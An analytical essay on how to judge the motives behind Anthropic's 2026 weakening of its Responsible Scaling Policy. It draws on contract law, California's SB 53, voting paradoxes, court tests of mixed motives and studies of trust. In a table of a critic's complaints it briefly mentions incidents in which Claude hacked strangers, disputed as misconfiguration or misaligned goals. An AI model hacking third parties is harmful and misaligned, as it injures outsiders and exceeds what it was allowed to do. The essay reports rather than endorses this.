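Silence about a change is much better evidence of bad faith when the company must have known that the change mattered. For example, a developer might delete its promise of outside testing a week before a release, list twelve trivial edits in its changelog, and tell a journalist who asks that nothing important has changed. Carelessness would not explain all of that. Where the evidence is weaker, an assessor can still criticise the omission, without establishing a motive, because it left readers relying on a promise that no longer existed.

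### How contract law uses good faith

The Responsible Scaling Policy is probably not a contract with the public, but courts have had to distinguish the same kinds of failure in contract cases. Their starting point resembles Habryka's position, in that someone who breaks a contract normally owes compensation whatever their motive. Changed circumstances excuse them only in narrow cases, chiefly when an event that both sides had assumed would not happen makes keeping the contract impracticable or pointless. Ordinary competition is rarely enough to excuse a breach.

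Fraud is different because it depends on the promiser's state of mind. California's Civil Code defines fraud to include "a promise made without any intention of performing it". In *Lazar v. Superior Court* (1996), a man alleged that a company had promised him secure employment to persuade him to leave his job in New York and move his family to Los Angeles. He said the company was already planning a merger that would probably eliminate his new job. The state's Supreme Court allowed his fraud claim to go ahead, which meant he could seek punitive damages as well as compensation.

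Breaking a promise is not enough to prove fraud. In *Tenzer v. Superscope* (1985), the California Supreme Court required further evidence that the promiser never intended to perform. A California appeal court held in *Tarmann v. State Farm* (1991) that a promise made honestly but carelessly is not fraud. Under these rules, the known evidence about Anthropic's 2023 promise would fall well short of fraud, even if the promise was reckless in the way Thomas partly concedes.

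Courts also consider good faith when one side wants to change a contract. The Uniform Commercial Code, which governs sales of goods in most of the United States, lets the parties modify a contract without new payment if they act in good faith. In *Roth Steel v. Sharon Steel* (1983), a federal appeal court held that this requires both that the circumstances would have led an ordinary merchant to ask for the change and that they actually motivated the request. The steelmaker met the first requirement because its costs had risen sharply, but it failed the second because it had threatened to stop deliveries and offered a contractual justification only afterwards.

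*Badie v. Bank of America* (1998) is closer to the dispute over revision. The bank's customer agreements let it change their terms, and it used this power to require that disputes go to arbitration instead of court. A California appeal court ruled that the power covered only the kinds of change customers could have anticipated when they signed up. Aysja makes the same argument against Anthropic, saying that people expected it to adjust its safeguards as it learned more, not to remove the if-then structure. The case supports the moral complaint but doesn't create a legal one, because most readers of a safety framework, unlike the bank's customers, have no contract.

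### California's SB 53

California has brought some of these ideas into AI law. Since January 2026, the Transparency in Frontier Artificial Intelligence Act (SB 53) has required large developers to publish a safety framework and follow it. A developer that materially modifies its framework must publish the new text and "a justification for that modification within 30 days".

A justification is a reason that supports a change, whether or not it was the motive. A company that loosened its framework to save money could comply by publishing a respectable argument about competition, as long as it did not also mislead anyone. The Act separately forbids a "materially false or misleading statement" about catastrophic risk from a developer's models or its management of that risk. For large developers, the ban also covers statements about whether they follow their frameworks. An invented reason for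 removing a safeguard might violate this rule, depending on how a court read the rule.

The ban has an exception for a statement that "was made in good faith and was reasonable under the circumstances". Both conditions must hold, so a developer would not qualify if it honestly believed an absurd claim about its safeguards, or if it made a plausible claim it knew to be false. The Act is therefore stricter about recklessness than California's law of fraudulent promises. But it applies to statements about risk and compliance, so not every over-confident promise about the future is an offence.

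Zhu argues that the duty to justify a change leaves a gap, because a company can explain a revision in general terms without listing what it altered. The share of changes that companies did not fully announce was 60% before the Act took effect and 67% afterwards, but three revisions before and five after are too few to show that the law had any effect. Zhu proposes also requiring developers to list each material change and its direction. Readers could then check whether the stated reason covers every change, which would help them judge motives. Anthropic's argument about competitors, for example, is a reason for dropping the general pause, but not for ending its promise to keep a list of worrying capabilities.

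## Attributing a reason to a company whose members had different ones

SB 53 requires a developer to justify a change to its framework, as if a developer decided the way a person does. In practice, several people approve a revision, and they may want it for different reasons. An assessor who writes that "the company's motive was competition" may be describing a shared motive that never existed.

### Three directors and one vote

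Suppose the three directors of an AI developer vote on whether to drop its pause commitment. Ines thinks the capability thresholds that would trigger a pause are unscientific. Karl thinks competitors would overtake a company that paused. Ruth thinks the security measures needed to end a pause would cost too much. Each rejects the other two reasons. Karl, for instance, thinks the thresholds are sound and the security is affordable.

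| | Thresholds are unscientific | Competitors would overtake | Security costs too much | Drop the commitment? |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Ines | Yes | No | No | Yes |
| Karl | No | Yes | No | Yes |
| Ruth | No | No | Yes | Yes |
| Majority | No | No | No | Yes |

The vote is unanimous, but each reason for it is rejected by a majority. If the company announces that it acted because of competitors, Karl will recognise his reason, but Ines and Ruth will know it wasn't theirs.

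It is also unclear whether competition made any difference. If every competitor had gone bankrupt the week before, Karl would have voted to keep the commitment, but it would still have fallen by two votes to one. The same is true of the thresholds and the cost of security, so under majority rule no single reason was necessary. If the company's rules required unanimity, every reason would have been necessary, even with the directors' beliefs unchanged, because a single vote to keep the commitment would have saved it.

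Mixed motives also affect predictions about the company's other commitments. If the company has also promised an expensive annual security audit, only Ruth has a reason to drop it, and the other two would outvote her. If all three had shared her worry about cost, they would drop the audit as easily as they dropped the pause. A company whose directors had different reasons for weakening one commitment may therefore keep its others more reliably than a company whose directors shared a single motive. This no longer holds if the directors trade votes, for example if Ruth backs Karl's next proposal in return for his vote against the audit.

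### Can a company have a reason of its own?

The political scientist Kenneth Shepsle would attribute motives to the three directors but not to the company. In *Congress Is a "They," Not an "It"* (1992), he argued that "legislative intent" is a contradiction in terms. Members of a majority vote for the same bill with different aims, and the outcome depends on procedure as well as their aims.

A different board shows how. Its directors must choose between keeping a pause commitment, dropping it, and replacing it with a review by outsiders. They rank the options as follows:

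- Director A: drop, review, keep
- Director B: review, keep, drop
- Director C: keep, drop, review

Two of the three members prefer dropping the commitment over reviewing it, two prefer reviewing it over keeping it, and two prefer keeping it over dropping it. Whatever the board chooses, a majority would rather have something else. If the chair first holds a vote between dropping and reviewing, dropping wins but then loses to keeping, so the board keeps the commitment. If the chair starts with reviewing against keeping, reviewing wins but then loses to dropping, so the board drops it. An observer who inferred the board's purpose from the result would mostly learn the order in which the chair held the votes.

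In *Group Agency* (2011), the philosophers Christian List and Philip Pettit argue that a collective purpose is possible. In their account, an agent is anything that forms beliefs and goals and acts on them in a reasonably consistent way, and some groups qualify. But a group can't ensure consistency simply by taking a majority vote on each question. Suppose Ines, Karl and Ruth agree that the company should drop the commitment if, and only if, at least one of the three reasons is correct. A majority rejects each reason but a majority also accepts the conclusion, so the group's votes contradict each other.

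The board could avoid the contradiction by voting on the reasons and letting the decision follow, but it would then keep a commitment that all three directors want to drop. It could instead vote only on the decision, which would leave the company without a reason. Or the directors could keep talking until they settle on a reason that the company will act on from then on. If Ines and Ruth accept Karl's argument as the official one, then on List and Pettit's view, competition can become the company's reason even though only Karl finds his argument convincing.

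A company can adopt one official reason for a policy without acting in bad faith, even if its directors had different reasons, as long as it describes them accurately. It would mislead people if it announced that fear of competitors had persuaded the board, but it could honestly say that the directors had disagreed and that from now on it would treat competition as the reason for its policy.

Shepsle is right about the single vote, and the search for one motive behind it is hopeless. List and Pettit describe something that a company can acquire over time, if it has:

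- **Procedures.** Rules settle who decides, so that a decision belongs to the company and not just to whoever spoke last.
- **Adopted reasons.** The people with authority endorse a rationale along with the decision, and colleagues may hold them to it.
- **Consistency over time.** The company acts on the rationale in later decisions, including when it would prefer another one.

Anthropic has the procedures and has published a rationale. Its February announcement attributed the problem with the old policy to the combination of ambiguous thresholds, an anti-regulatory climate and requirements that one company could hardly meet alone. That wording doesn't make clear whether all three were necessary. If they were, a law imposing the same safeguards on every developer might remove the grounds for the change. If any one was enough, ambiguous thresholds would still justify it.

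People at the company have also stressed different reasons. Karnofsky puts design flaws first, Bowman a misjudged political environment, and Kaplan competitors' behaviour. According to Firstpost's *Anthropic no longer bound by its own AI safety pauses* (2026), the company told Business Insider that the decision reflected "heightened competition" and a lack of effective regulation. In Duffy and Eadicicco's CNN report, *Anthropic ditches its core safety promise*, a spokesperson emphasised transparency. More transparency is a merit of the new policy, but it does not explain why the company removed the old promise. None of these people has publicly rejected the others' reasons, so Anthropic looks less divided than the three directors.

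Outsiders sometimes supply their own reasons for a company's decision. Duffy and Eadicicco write that Anthropic, in its blog post, presented the old policy's shortcomings as a possible obstacle to competing in a growing market. Anthropic did not write this in the post, and mentioned competitiveness only as a priority of governments. In SouthGATV's *Anthropic ditches its core safety promise*, the former Pentagon official Michael Horowitz attributes the change to the company's confidence in its product. An assessor should distinguish these interpretations from the reasons Anthropic adopted.

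Whether Anthropic has acted consistently with its stated reasons is harder to judge after only nine months. If the problem was that no company could meet some requirements alone, Anthropic should have kept the ones it could meet alone, and it did keep the level 3 protections. The July change that let fewer employees see the unredacted Risk Reports fits none of the reasons in the announcement, though it was small and Anthropic gave a separate reason for it. The release pause of 30 November doesn't contradict Kaplan's statement that stopping would help nobody, because he was talking about stopping training. Nor does it contradict Karnofsky, who objected to promising a pause in advance. So far, an assessor can fairly speak of the company's adopted reasons, but any claim about what motivated the decision should name the people whose motives it describes.

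### Mixed motives and selection

Assessors use "mixed motives" for several situations that call for different evidence.

One person may have several reasons. A director who thinks the thresholds are unscientific may also own shares that would fall in value during a pause. She may not know which consideration moved her, so her own account is weak evidence. Her actions are better evidence when the two reasons favor different choices. If better science produced stricter thresholds, and she supported them although they delayed a launch, the shares were probably not decisive.

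When people have different reasons, as Ines, Karl and Ruth do, the assessor needs to know who influenced the decision. In *Responsible Scaling Policy v3*, Karnofsky takes significant responsibility for the change, which he had been pushing for since February 2025. His reasons are therefore better evidence of why the proposal existed than those of a colleague who defended it online afterwards, but the board may have approved it for other reasons.

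Selection is harder to notice because every argument may be sincere. Suppose employees propose forty changes to a framework in a year. Half would speed up releases and half would slow them down, with equally good arguments on each side. Managers approve sixteen that speed up releases and six that slow them down, so 73% of the 22 adopted changes suit the business. The managers may also be sincere, and produce this result by asking for a little more evidence whenever a proposal would delay a launch.

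Interviews with the people who wrote the 22 successful proposals would reveal no bad faith. The evidence of selection is in the 18 proposals that failed, which outsiders rarely see. Hiring and promotion can have the same effect if they favor people who find convenient arguments convincing. Selection differs from motivated reasoning, in which people's interests distort their own beliefs, because it can happen in a company where everyone reasons well.

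For someone relying on the remaining commitments, selection may be as worrying as greed. If a company tends to accept arguments that speed up releases, its commitments will loosen year after year, even if each argument is honest. Zhu found mostly weakenings, which is consistent with selection but also with the first frameworks having been too strict, so the pattern alone can't show which explanation is right.

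Karnofsky helped METR develop policies of this kind in 2023, and argued at the time that they could contain escape clauses. He joined Anthropic full-time in January 2025, with the policy as his main task, and began to push for the rewrite the next month. A sceptic might say that Anthropic made its policy more flexible because it had hired an advocate of flexibility, but a company that wanted an expert on such policies, whatever his opinions, would probably have hired him too.

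The rewrite's slow progress is also some evidence against selection. If Anthropic approved whatever suited it, a change this convenient probably would not have taken a year. However, in an answer quoted by thezvi, Drake Thomas recalls less ambiguous versions of the policy that also "took ages to ship". Anthropic could settle much of this by publishing how many proposals to tighten and to loosen the policy it has considered, how long each took and how many it rejected.

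### The week of the Pentagon's ultimatum

Timing is the easiest evidence of motive for outsiders to get, and version 3.0 appeared at a suspicious moment. Engadget's *Anthropic weakens its safety pledge* linked it to news from the same day that the US defence secretary, Pete Hegseth, was pressing Anthropic to give the military unrestricted access to Claude.

Press accounts are unreliable on the order of events. Duffy and Eadicicco place Hegseth's ultimatum on the Tuesday in one paragraph and on the day before in another. In *Anthropic PBC v. U.S. Department of War* (2026), the US District Court for the Northern District of California gives an undisputed account in which Hegseth met Amodei on Tuesday 24 February.

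| Date | Event | Bearing on the Pentagon theory |
|---|---|---|
| January 2025 | Anthropic staff can read early discussion of something like version 3.0 | The idea came before the Pentagon's demand |
| February 2025 | Karnofsky begins to push for the rewrite | Same |
| Autumn 2025 | The Pentagon tells Anthropic to remove all restrictions on its use of Claude | Pressure could begin to affect the drafts |
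| Around the end of 2025 | Many staff can read drafts close to version 3.0 | Most of the content came before the ultimatum |
| 24 February 2026 | Anthropic publishes version 3.0; Hegseth sets a deadline of 27 February | The coincidence that needs explaining |
| 26 February 2026 | Amodei publicly refuses the demand | Anthropic did not give the Pentagon what it wanted |

The drafting history rules out the simplest version of the theory. Anthropic had the idea for the rewrite at least half a year before the demand, so the demand could not have prompted it, and nobody could have written the policy, its Roadmap and its first Risk Report in response to a meeting on the day they appeared. But Thomas's dates allow for influence on the last drafts, which circulated while Amodei and an under secretary were exchanging contract language. Mowshowitz reports that the board approved the change only very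 recently, so the date of publication could also have been influenced.

What Hegseth demanded is better evidence. He wanted a contract that allowed "all lawful uses" of Claude. Anthropic had agreed to drop most of its restrictions on military customers but refused to drop those on lethal autonomous warfare and mass surveillance of Americans. Those restrictions were in a usage policy, not the Responsible Scaling Policy, so removing the pause commitment gave the Pentagon nothing it had asked for. Two days later Anthropic refused the demand, although Hegseth had threatened either to exclude the company as a military supply-chain risk or to compel it to supply Claude without the restrictions.

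Some illustrative numbers show how these facts combine. Suppose an observer had thought there was a 5% chance that pressure from the Pentagon would lead Anthropic to drop the pause commitment. If it did, the change might have had a 50% chance of appearing in the week of the ultimatum. If the two were unrelated, the nearly finished drafts could have been published in any of about ten weeks, so the chance was 10%. The timing therefore multiplies the odds that pressure caused the change by five, which raises the probability to 21%. But Anthropic then refused the Pentagon's actual demand. If a company that had just given way would refuse 20% of the time, and one that hadn't would refuse 80% of the time, the probability falls to about 6%.

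Even a fivefold increase is probably too large, because the dispute lasted for months. Hegseth issued a memorandum on contract terms on 9 January, Amodei discussed the subject with the New York Times on 12 February, and Anthropic was formally designated a supply chain risk on 3 March. Journalists would have noticed a coincidence if version 3.0 had appeared near any of these dates.

A source told Duffy and Eadicicco that the policy change had nothing to do with the Pentagon talks. This denial is weak evidence, because someone close to the company would probably have said so whether or not it was true. Anthropic itself cited the anti-regulatory climate, which supports the broader claim that politics in Washington influenced the change. But there is little evidence that Hegseth's threat caused it.

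### How courts handle several reasons

Judges often have to attribute a reason to a school board, a firm or a government department. They start by distinguishing a motivating factor, which is a consideration that played a part in the decision, from a but-for cause, without which the decision would have been different.

The US Supreme Court combined them in *Mt. Healthy City School District Board of Education v. Doyle* (1977). Doyle, an untenured Ohio teacher, had told a radio station about a memo on how teachers should dress. He had also made an obscene gesture at two girls. The board declined to renew his contract, and its superintendent cited both the radio call and the gesture. A lower court ordered the board to take him back because the call was constitutionally protected speech and had played a substantial part in the decision.

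The Supreme Court unanimously sent the case back. Doyle had met his burden of showing that his protected speech was a motivating factor, but the board was entitled to a chance to show that it would have let him go anyway. Without that chance, a teacher whom the board was about to drop for good reasons could keep his job by calling a radio station first.

*Price Waterhouse v. Hopkins* (1989) applied a similar test to an accounting firm whose partners disagreed. Of the 32 partners who commented on Ann Hopkins's candidacy for partnership, 13 supported her and 8 opposed her. Some complained that she was harsh with staff, but others thought her manner was wrong for a woman, and one advised her to wear make-up and jewellery. Most of the justices held that once Hopkins had shown that her sex played a part, the firm had to prove that it would have made the same decision without it. Congress changed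 the rule for such cases in 1991. An employer now violates the law if sex was a motivating factor, and proving that it would have made the same decision anyway only limits the remedy.

In *Village of Arlington Heights v. Metropolitan Housing Development Corp.* (1977), the Supreme Court explained how to infer a hidden purpose from circumstances. A village near Chicago had refused to rezone land for racially integrated housing. The Court told judges to look at the effects of such a decision, its history, the sequence of events before it, departures from normal procedure or normal priorities, and what the decision-makers said at the time. It found no proof of a discriminatory purpose. The village had zoned the land for single-family houses since 1959, so it had not created the rule to block this project.

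In *Department of Commerce v. New York* (2019), the Supreme Court reviewed commerce secretary Wilbur Ross's decision to ask about citizenship in the 2020 census. Ross said that the Justice Department needed the data to enforce the Voting Rights Act. Internal documents showed that he had wanted the question since early in his tenure, and that his staff had looked for a department that would request it. The Court accepted that he could lawfully have added the question, and that officials may have unstated reasons as well as stated ones. But it sent the decision back because the stated reason appeared to be contrived.

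In August 2026 the US District Court for the Northern District of California used some of this reasoning in Anthropic's own case. It had to decide whether the government had blacklisted the company for its public criticism. The government argued that it would have seen the same risk if Anthropic had refused the contract terms in silence. The court replied that the government had to show it *would* have acted the same way, not just that it *could* have. Anthropic's restrictions had been in place for two years, and the department had given it a top secret clearance during that time. Nobody on record had mentioned a supply chain risk until the dispute became public, and the punishment came the day after Amodei's public refusal.

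The court also had to deal with officials who had different aims. On 4 March, after Hegseth had signed the designation, his under secretary was still trying to close a deal and wrote to Amodei that "we are very close here". The government said this showed it was not punishing speech. The court concluded the opposite, reasoning that if the department was still willing to negotiate the contract, it was evidently punishing something other than Anthropic's position on the contract. In September, a federal appeals court upheld a parallel designation under a different law, so judges have not all agreed about the government's case.

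### What an assessor can borrow

A court can order people to hand over their emails and testify under oath, but an assessor of safety frameworks has only published documents, leaks and whatever employees choose to say. Some of the legal tests are therefore harder for an assessor to apply than others.

The requirement to show "would have" rather than "could have" applies fully here. People who defend version 3.0 often show that a careful company could have adopted it for good reasons. This is relevant to its merits, but it does not show that Anthropic would have adopted it if pausing had not put the company at a disadvantage.

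The shifting burden of proof applies only partly to a company in this position. If critics produce real evidence that a discreditable reason played a role, they can fairly ask the company for documents showing that it would have made the same decision anyway, because only the company has them. But the company has no duty to answer and may stay silent on a lawyer's advice, so an assessor should not treat silence as a confession.

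Outsiders can gather most of the kinds of evidence listed in *Arlington Heights* by comparing versions of the policy, putting events in order and collecting statements. The missing redline for version 3.0 is a departure from Anthropic's normal procedure, but it is weak evidence because the company announced the main change openly. Outsiders cannot see the board minutes, which might show which arguments the directors discussed.

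The finding in *Department of Commerce* is the hardest to reproduce, since it depended on internal documents. An outsider can still check whether a company had decided before its stated reason existed. Anthropic's main example of an ambiguous threshold is biology, where the problem became acute in May 2025. Karnofsky had begun to push for the rewrite three months earlier, so the events of May can't have started the process, though they may well have persuaded others to support it. People often find further arguments for something they already favour, and doing so is much less serious than asking another department to invent one.

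Judges look for reasons that the law forbids, such as race or protected speech. But no law forbids an AI developer to consider revenue, so an assessor has to explain which reasons would count against the company, preferably before looking for them. The 1991 change to the law on mixed motives is also a useful model. A discreditable reason may justify criticism even if the outcome would have been the same without it, but a demand that the company reverse the revision needs a stronger case.

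### Asking about pressures instead of motives

Outsiders can learn little about anyone's motives, so it may be better to ask which pressures a company's decisions respond to and what it would have done without them. This works for one person with several reasons, a divided board, or a company that selects convenient arguments, because it only requires comparing decisions made under different conditions. It also lets people who rely on the remaining commitments forecast when the company will weaken those too, which is what they most need to know.

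Under Version 3.0, Anthropic still promises to delay if it has a highly capable model and a clear lead, but no longer promises to stop when a careless competitor is close. The main difference between the two situations is the nearby competitor. If ambiguous thresholds had been the whole problem, Anthropic would have had reason to drop both promises. This suggests that Anthropic would have kept more of its pause commitment without competition, whatever each director was thinking. This evidence is limited because a promise that applies only when the company is comfortably ahead is easy to keep.

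Anthropic bore the cost of the level 3 safeguards, but dropped its general commitment to pause before it had to stop development. Outside the policy, it then risked a $200 million agreement, and its business with every defence contractor, rather than allow two uses of Claude. On this record, the company will accept large commercial losses for a principle, but resists obligations that could make it fall behind in developing AI. That description is more useful than "sincere" or "greedy", and it shows which promises deserve the most suspicion.

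However, the record is short, and its cases differ in more than one respect. Duffy and Eadicicco report that AI researchers applauded Anthropic's stand against the Pentagon, so the company gained some goodwill from refusing. A general pause might have brought goodwill too, but it would have lasted much longer and cost more. Comparisons with other developers help a little, since several have also retreated from pledges to pause. This suggests a common pressure, though companies may also copy one another.

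Asking what would have happened without a particular reason can mislead when several pressures are each close to sufficient. In the vote by Ines, Karl and Ruth, a majority would still have dropped the commitment if just one reason, whether competition, doubts about thresholds or security costs, had been absent. Testing the reasons one at a time would therefore suggest that nothing caused the decision. The legal scholar Richard Wright proposed a better test, which counts a factor as a cause if it was a necessary part of some set of conditions sufficient to produce the result. Any two of the directors' reasons were enough to carry the vote, but no single one was, so all three count as causes. An assessor who wants to know what would bring the pause commitment back should therefore consider removing pressures in pairs, since a treaty that bound every competitor, for example, would win over only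 Karl.

Explaining a decision by the pressures on a company also leaves some people's questions unanswered. An employee who joined Anthropic because of its pause commitment may accept that competition explains the commitment's removal and still want to know whether anyone deceived her. She would have to find out what the people who recruited her believed at the time, which she can't learn by comparing company decisions.

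## Errors and side effects of judging motives

Anyone looking for the motive behind a revision has to judge what other people believed, as does an employee who wants to know whether her recruiters deceived her. In psychology experiments on such judgements, observers drew large conclusions about character from small cues, including how someone described a failure.

### Mistakes and dishonesty

In *Removing the Shadow of Suspicion*, Kim, Ferrin and colleagues (2004) asked 200 students to play a manager hiring a tax accountant. In a filmed interview, the recruiter told the candidate that people at her last firm had accused her of understating a client's capital gains. Some students heard that she had not known the tax rules, and others that she had done it on purpose. She then either apologised and promised it would not happen again, or denied it and blamed office politics. In a second experiment,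 another 444 students also read an official ruling that she was guilty or innocent. The table shows how they rated her integrity on a scale from 1 to 7.

| Accusation | Her response | No ruling | Ruled guilty | Ruled innocent |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| She did not know the rules | Apology | 5.32 | 4.60 | 5.34 |
| She did not know the rules | Denial | 4.27 | 2.62 | 5.07 |
| She did it on purpose | Apology | 2.73 | 2.63 | 3.39 |
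| She did it on purpose | Denial | 4.39 | 2.72 | 5.30 |

The faulty tax return was the same in every version, but she had a good reputation for integrity after apologizing for ignorance and a bad one after apologizing for dishonesty. Kim and colleagues attribute this difference to what people think a single act proves. People think only a capable player hits a home run, so one success shows ability, and a later failure does little to disprove it. But they think an honest person never embezzles, while an embezzler may behave honestly for years, so one dishonest act counts heavily and later good conduct hardly helps.

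When the board found that she had cheated on purpose, her false denial did not further lower her integrity rating. Students were less willing to hire her than if she had confessed (2.82 against 4.07), but the lie did her almost no harm on most measures. In later experiments by members of the same team, apologies also worked better for incompetence and denials for dishonesty.

A company that weakens a safety commitment has a reason to call its failure a mistake, whether or not it was one, because people judge mistakes less harshly than betrayals. An assessor who accepts that label too quickly will be too lenient, and accepting a critic's charge of betrayal too quickly will make the assessor too harsh, so it is safer to establish first what people knew and did.

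### Why people dislike hypocrites

In *Why Do We Hate Hypocrites?* (2017), Jillian Jordan and three colleagues at Yale tested their theory that people object less to hypocrites' inconsistency than to the false signal they send about their own behavior. A cheater who condemns cheating gives the impression of not cheating, and so gains a reputation they have not earned.

The Association for Psychological Science's *We Dislike Hypocrites Because They Deceive Us* describes the five studies. In the first, 619 people read about characters such as an athlete on a team where someone was taking drugs. Participants thought better of a character who condemned the wrongdoing only if they did not know how that character behaved. In the second, condemning a wrong improved a character's reputation more than saying "I don't do that".

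The third study, with 451 people, compared three characters who did the same thing, such as downloading music illegally. On average, the one who had condemned it was rated 32, the one who had denied doing it 36, and the one who had said nothing 45, where a higher number is better. In the fourth study, "honest hypocrites", who condemned the behaviour but admitted sometimes doing it, were judged no worse than people who had kept quiet. In the fifth, confessing to an unrelated wrong did not help, because it left the false impression in place.

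A student repeated the third study with 338 people and again found that both the hypocrite and the liar were judged much more harshly than the silent wrongdoer. The difference between the hypocrite and the liar was too small to detect in a sample of that size. The main result therefore replicated, whereas *Eleven years of student replication projects* (Boyce, Mathur and Frank, 2023) reports that only 49% of 176 replications by graduate students succeeded. *When does moral engagement risk triggering a hypocrite penalty?* (Jordan and Sommers, 2022), a review of the research, concludes that hypocrites sometimes, but not always, incur the penalty. Other experiments found a smaller penalty in Indonesia, India and Japan than in the United States.

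These studies examine how people judge others, and they cannot establish whether a particular company is honest. The participants rated fictional individuals they had just met. A company has many decision-makers and a long record, and it can respond to a scandal by dismissing a manager or setting up an oversight committee. Kim and colleagues did not test such responses. *An Empirical Examination of Organisational Trust Recovery* is more relevant because it compares six ways organisations try to win back customers, and it also finds apology and denial the most effective. But a customer's satisfaction is quite different from an official's confidence that a developer will hold back a dangerous model.

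### Two lists about Anthropic

In October 2026, critics and defenders of Anthropic argued unusually directly about its character. The company had shared a draft AI bill with Congress, the draft had leaked, and Anthropic had responded to the backlash. On 19 October, Nathan Calvin, chief strategy officer of the advocacy group Encode AI, wrote that the response was "still not really engaging with the heart" of the issue (Constantin, 2026, *I take responsibility*). Dario Amodei, Anthropic's chief executive, answered him at length two days later.

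Mowshowitz (2026), in *Anthropic Versus Anthropic*, sets out Calvin's nine complaints and summarises Amodei's answers:

| Calvin's complaints | Amodei's answer |
|---|---|
| A team designing Anthropic's own chips; deals for $500 billion of computing power; Claude now leading 26% of AI development tasks; heavy spending on speeding up AI research | Ordinary business that began before he called for the industry to slow down |
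| The loss of the unilateral commitments in version 3.0; a separate, weaker compliance framework with nothing binding on the internal use of models | Anthropic needed the flexibility |
| A letter to Congress, later walked back, that blamed incidents in which Claude hacked strangers on misconfiguration and not on misaligned goals; the comment "you can't do safety from second place"; the draft bill, which would have overridden parts of state law | Anthropic could have handled these better, and he takes responsibility |

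Amodei then listed nine acts from the past year that he said had hurt Anthropic commercially and made AI safer, from supporting California's SB 53 to delaying the release of its Mythos models. He remarked that people could suggest an ulterior motive for each. In his view, the nine acts far outweighed Calvin's list.

The two lists are a good test for anyone who judges motives, because both men cite real conduct and reach opposite conclusions.

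### Blaming character for what the situation explains

Edward Jones and Victor Harris demonstrated this error in 1967 by having people read essays for or against Fidel Castro and estimate what the writers really thought. Readers inferred the writers' opinions from the essays even when they knew the writers had been told which side to take. On a scale from 10 to 70, they put the true attitude of these pro-Castro writers at about 44 and that of the anti-Castro writers at about 23.

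An assessor can detect this error by looking at other companies in the same position. If developers with very different leaders do the same thing under the same pressure, the pressure explains most of it. By this test, Calvin's first four complaints are poor evidence about character, because any developer trying to stay at the frontier needs enormous computing power and will use its own models to speed up its research. Amodei's answer that this is ordinary business is therefore fair, though incomplete.

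The same test helps with the pause commitment. In the AI Now Institute's *AI company Anthropic amends core safety principle amid growing competition in sector*, the institute's chief AI scientist, Heidy Khlaaf, makes a claim about Anthropic's character, saying that the company is dropping a "veneer of safety" it had used to market itself. But the Future of Life Institute's experts found that OpenAI, Google DeepMind and Meta, which had marketed themselves differently, had also retreated from pausing. Khlaaf also complains that Anthropic has focused on future catastrophes at the expense of present harms since its first policy, a criticism that does not depend on this revision.

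Calvin's complaint about the compliance framework is more revealing, because he says Anthropic was the first company to create a weaker document of this kind. A company that acts first cannot say it was only keeping up with others. Its legal situation may still explain part of the decision, since a developer that faces fines for breaking its framework has a reason to promise less in the enforceable version.

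People can also make the opposite error and let the situation excuse everything. Spending $500 billion on computing power is ordinary for a company that has decided to race, but Anthropic's leaders made that decision and renew it with each deal. They deserve more blame for choosing to race than for what they do under the pressure that follows.

### Letting a good motive excuse a bad text

An assessor who believes Anthropic's leaders are conscientious may read a loose clause more kindly than it deserves. To catch this, the assessor can replace Anthropic's name with a rival's and reread the document. If a clause that seemed sensibly flexible from Anthropic seems alarming from xAI, the assessor's judgment was based on their opinion of the company instead of the clause's wording.

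The clearest case is the leaked bill, which according to Calvin would have set an enormously high bar for the federal government to block the development or deployment of an AI system. Such a law protects every developer, including any that its drafters distrust. Even if Anthropic's motives were perfect, they would be no reason to support the bill, because nobody could rely on OpenAI or Meta to share them. After comparing the bill's provisions, Mowshowitz doubted that it was better than passing nothing, given how much state law it would have overridden.

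The motives of the people who wrote a company's safety framework help predict how they will apply a loosely worded clause. But executives leave, and their successors inherit the text. If an assessor gives a clause credit because of the people behind it, the assessor should name them in the verdict, so that readers know to revisit it when those people leave.

### Theories that no conduct could refute

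Amodei's remark about ulterior motives points to a real problem, because a determined cynic can find a selfish motive for any decision. The cynic can say Anthropic released a powerful model for money or held one back for publicity. Supporters can just as easily find a good motive for either choice. Amodei calls his strategy a "race to the top", in which Anthropic raises standards across the industry by showing that developers can build AI responsibly, and he says this works far better if the company is at the frontier. Supporters can therefore say that a delay sets a good example and that a release preserves the influence the example depends on.

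People who hold a theory about the company's motives show this error when they cannot name anything the company might do that would change their minds. They should name such an action in advance, because any event is easy to explain afterwards. A cynic might say, "I would think better of Anthropic if it held back its best model for three months while a rival sold an equally good one." A supporter might say, "I would think worse of Anthropic if a rival overtook it and it responded by releasing a model without the safeguards it had called necessary."

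Karpf's *Who Should Pace the Frontier?* (2026) partly passes this test. He thinks Amodei sincerely worries about AI but puts his commercial ambitions first, citing as evidence that Amodei "is not worried enough to delay going public". If Anthropic had delayed its stock market listing for safety, Karpf would have had to reconsider.

He also says Amodei has only ever supported regulation that gives Anthropic an advantage over its competitors. This charge is harder to refute, but it could apply to a company with good motives as easily as one with bad motives. Any company that adopts a safety practice and then asks the government to require it will have an advantage, because its competitors still have to catch up. A better test would be whether Anthropic has backed a rule that it did not yet meet. Amodei says it argued for a stronger version of SB 53 than the one that passed, so someone could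 check whether that version would have required Anthropic to change its own practices.

Karpf also writes that nobody can read Amodei's essay neutrally. People who think of Amodei as "the good AI guy" will find responsible leadership in it, and people who think he is a huckster will find more salesmanship. That may be true of most readers, but Karpf's own best argument is equally strong whatever Amodei's motives are. In response to Amodei's proposal that outside evaluators work inside each company, Karpf asks who would pay them, and predicts that if they earned a fifth of what the employees beside them did, they would eventually apply for jobs there.

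### When a costly act is informative

Amodei's reply depends on costly signals, which are actions that show something about an actor because a different kind of actor would find them too expensive. The cost must deter one kind of actor but not the other, so a large cost alone is not enough. Suppose that delaying a model costs a company 100 in lost sales but saves it 30 in lawsuits and bad publicity. A company that also values the public's safety at 90 gets a total benefit of 120, which exceeds the 100 in lost sales, so it delays. A company that cares only about money gets a benefit of just 30, so it releases the model. Observers who see a delay can therefore tell that the company values safety.

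Now suppose the lawsuits and publicity would have cost 110. Both companies delay, and observers learn nothing about which is which, even though each has still lost 100 in sales. An act is informative only if

benefit to the firm < cost < benefit to the firm + value it places on safety

A selfish benefit therefore proves little unless it would have outweighed the decision's downsides by itself. People find it difficult to distinguish a benefit that was merely present from one that would have been enough. Psychologists have found that observers judge a choice made for both charitable and commercial reasons as less ethical than a purely commercial one, and a replication with 501 people confirmed this. An assessor who judged this way would think worse of a company that profited from protecting the public than of one that ignored the public altogether.

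The table below applies the test to Amodei's list. The last column gives the kind of benefit that a sceptic might suggest.

| Act | Cost to Anthropic | Possible benefit to Anthropic |
|---|---|---|
| Supporting SB 53 | Political risk when AI regulation was unpopular | Competitors have to adopt practices it already had |
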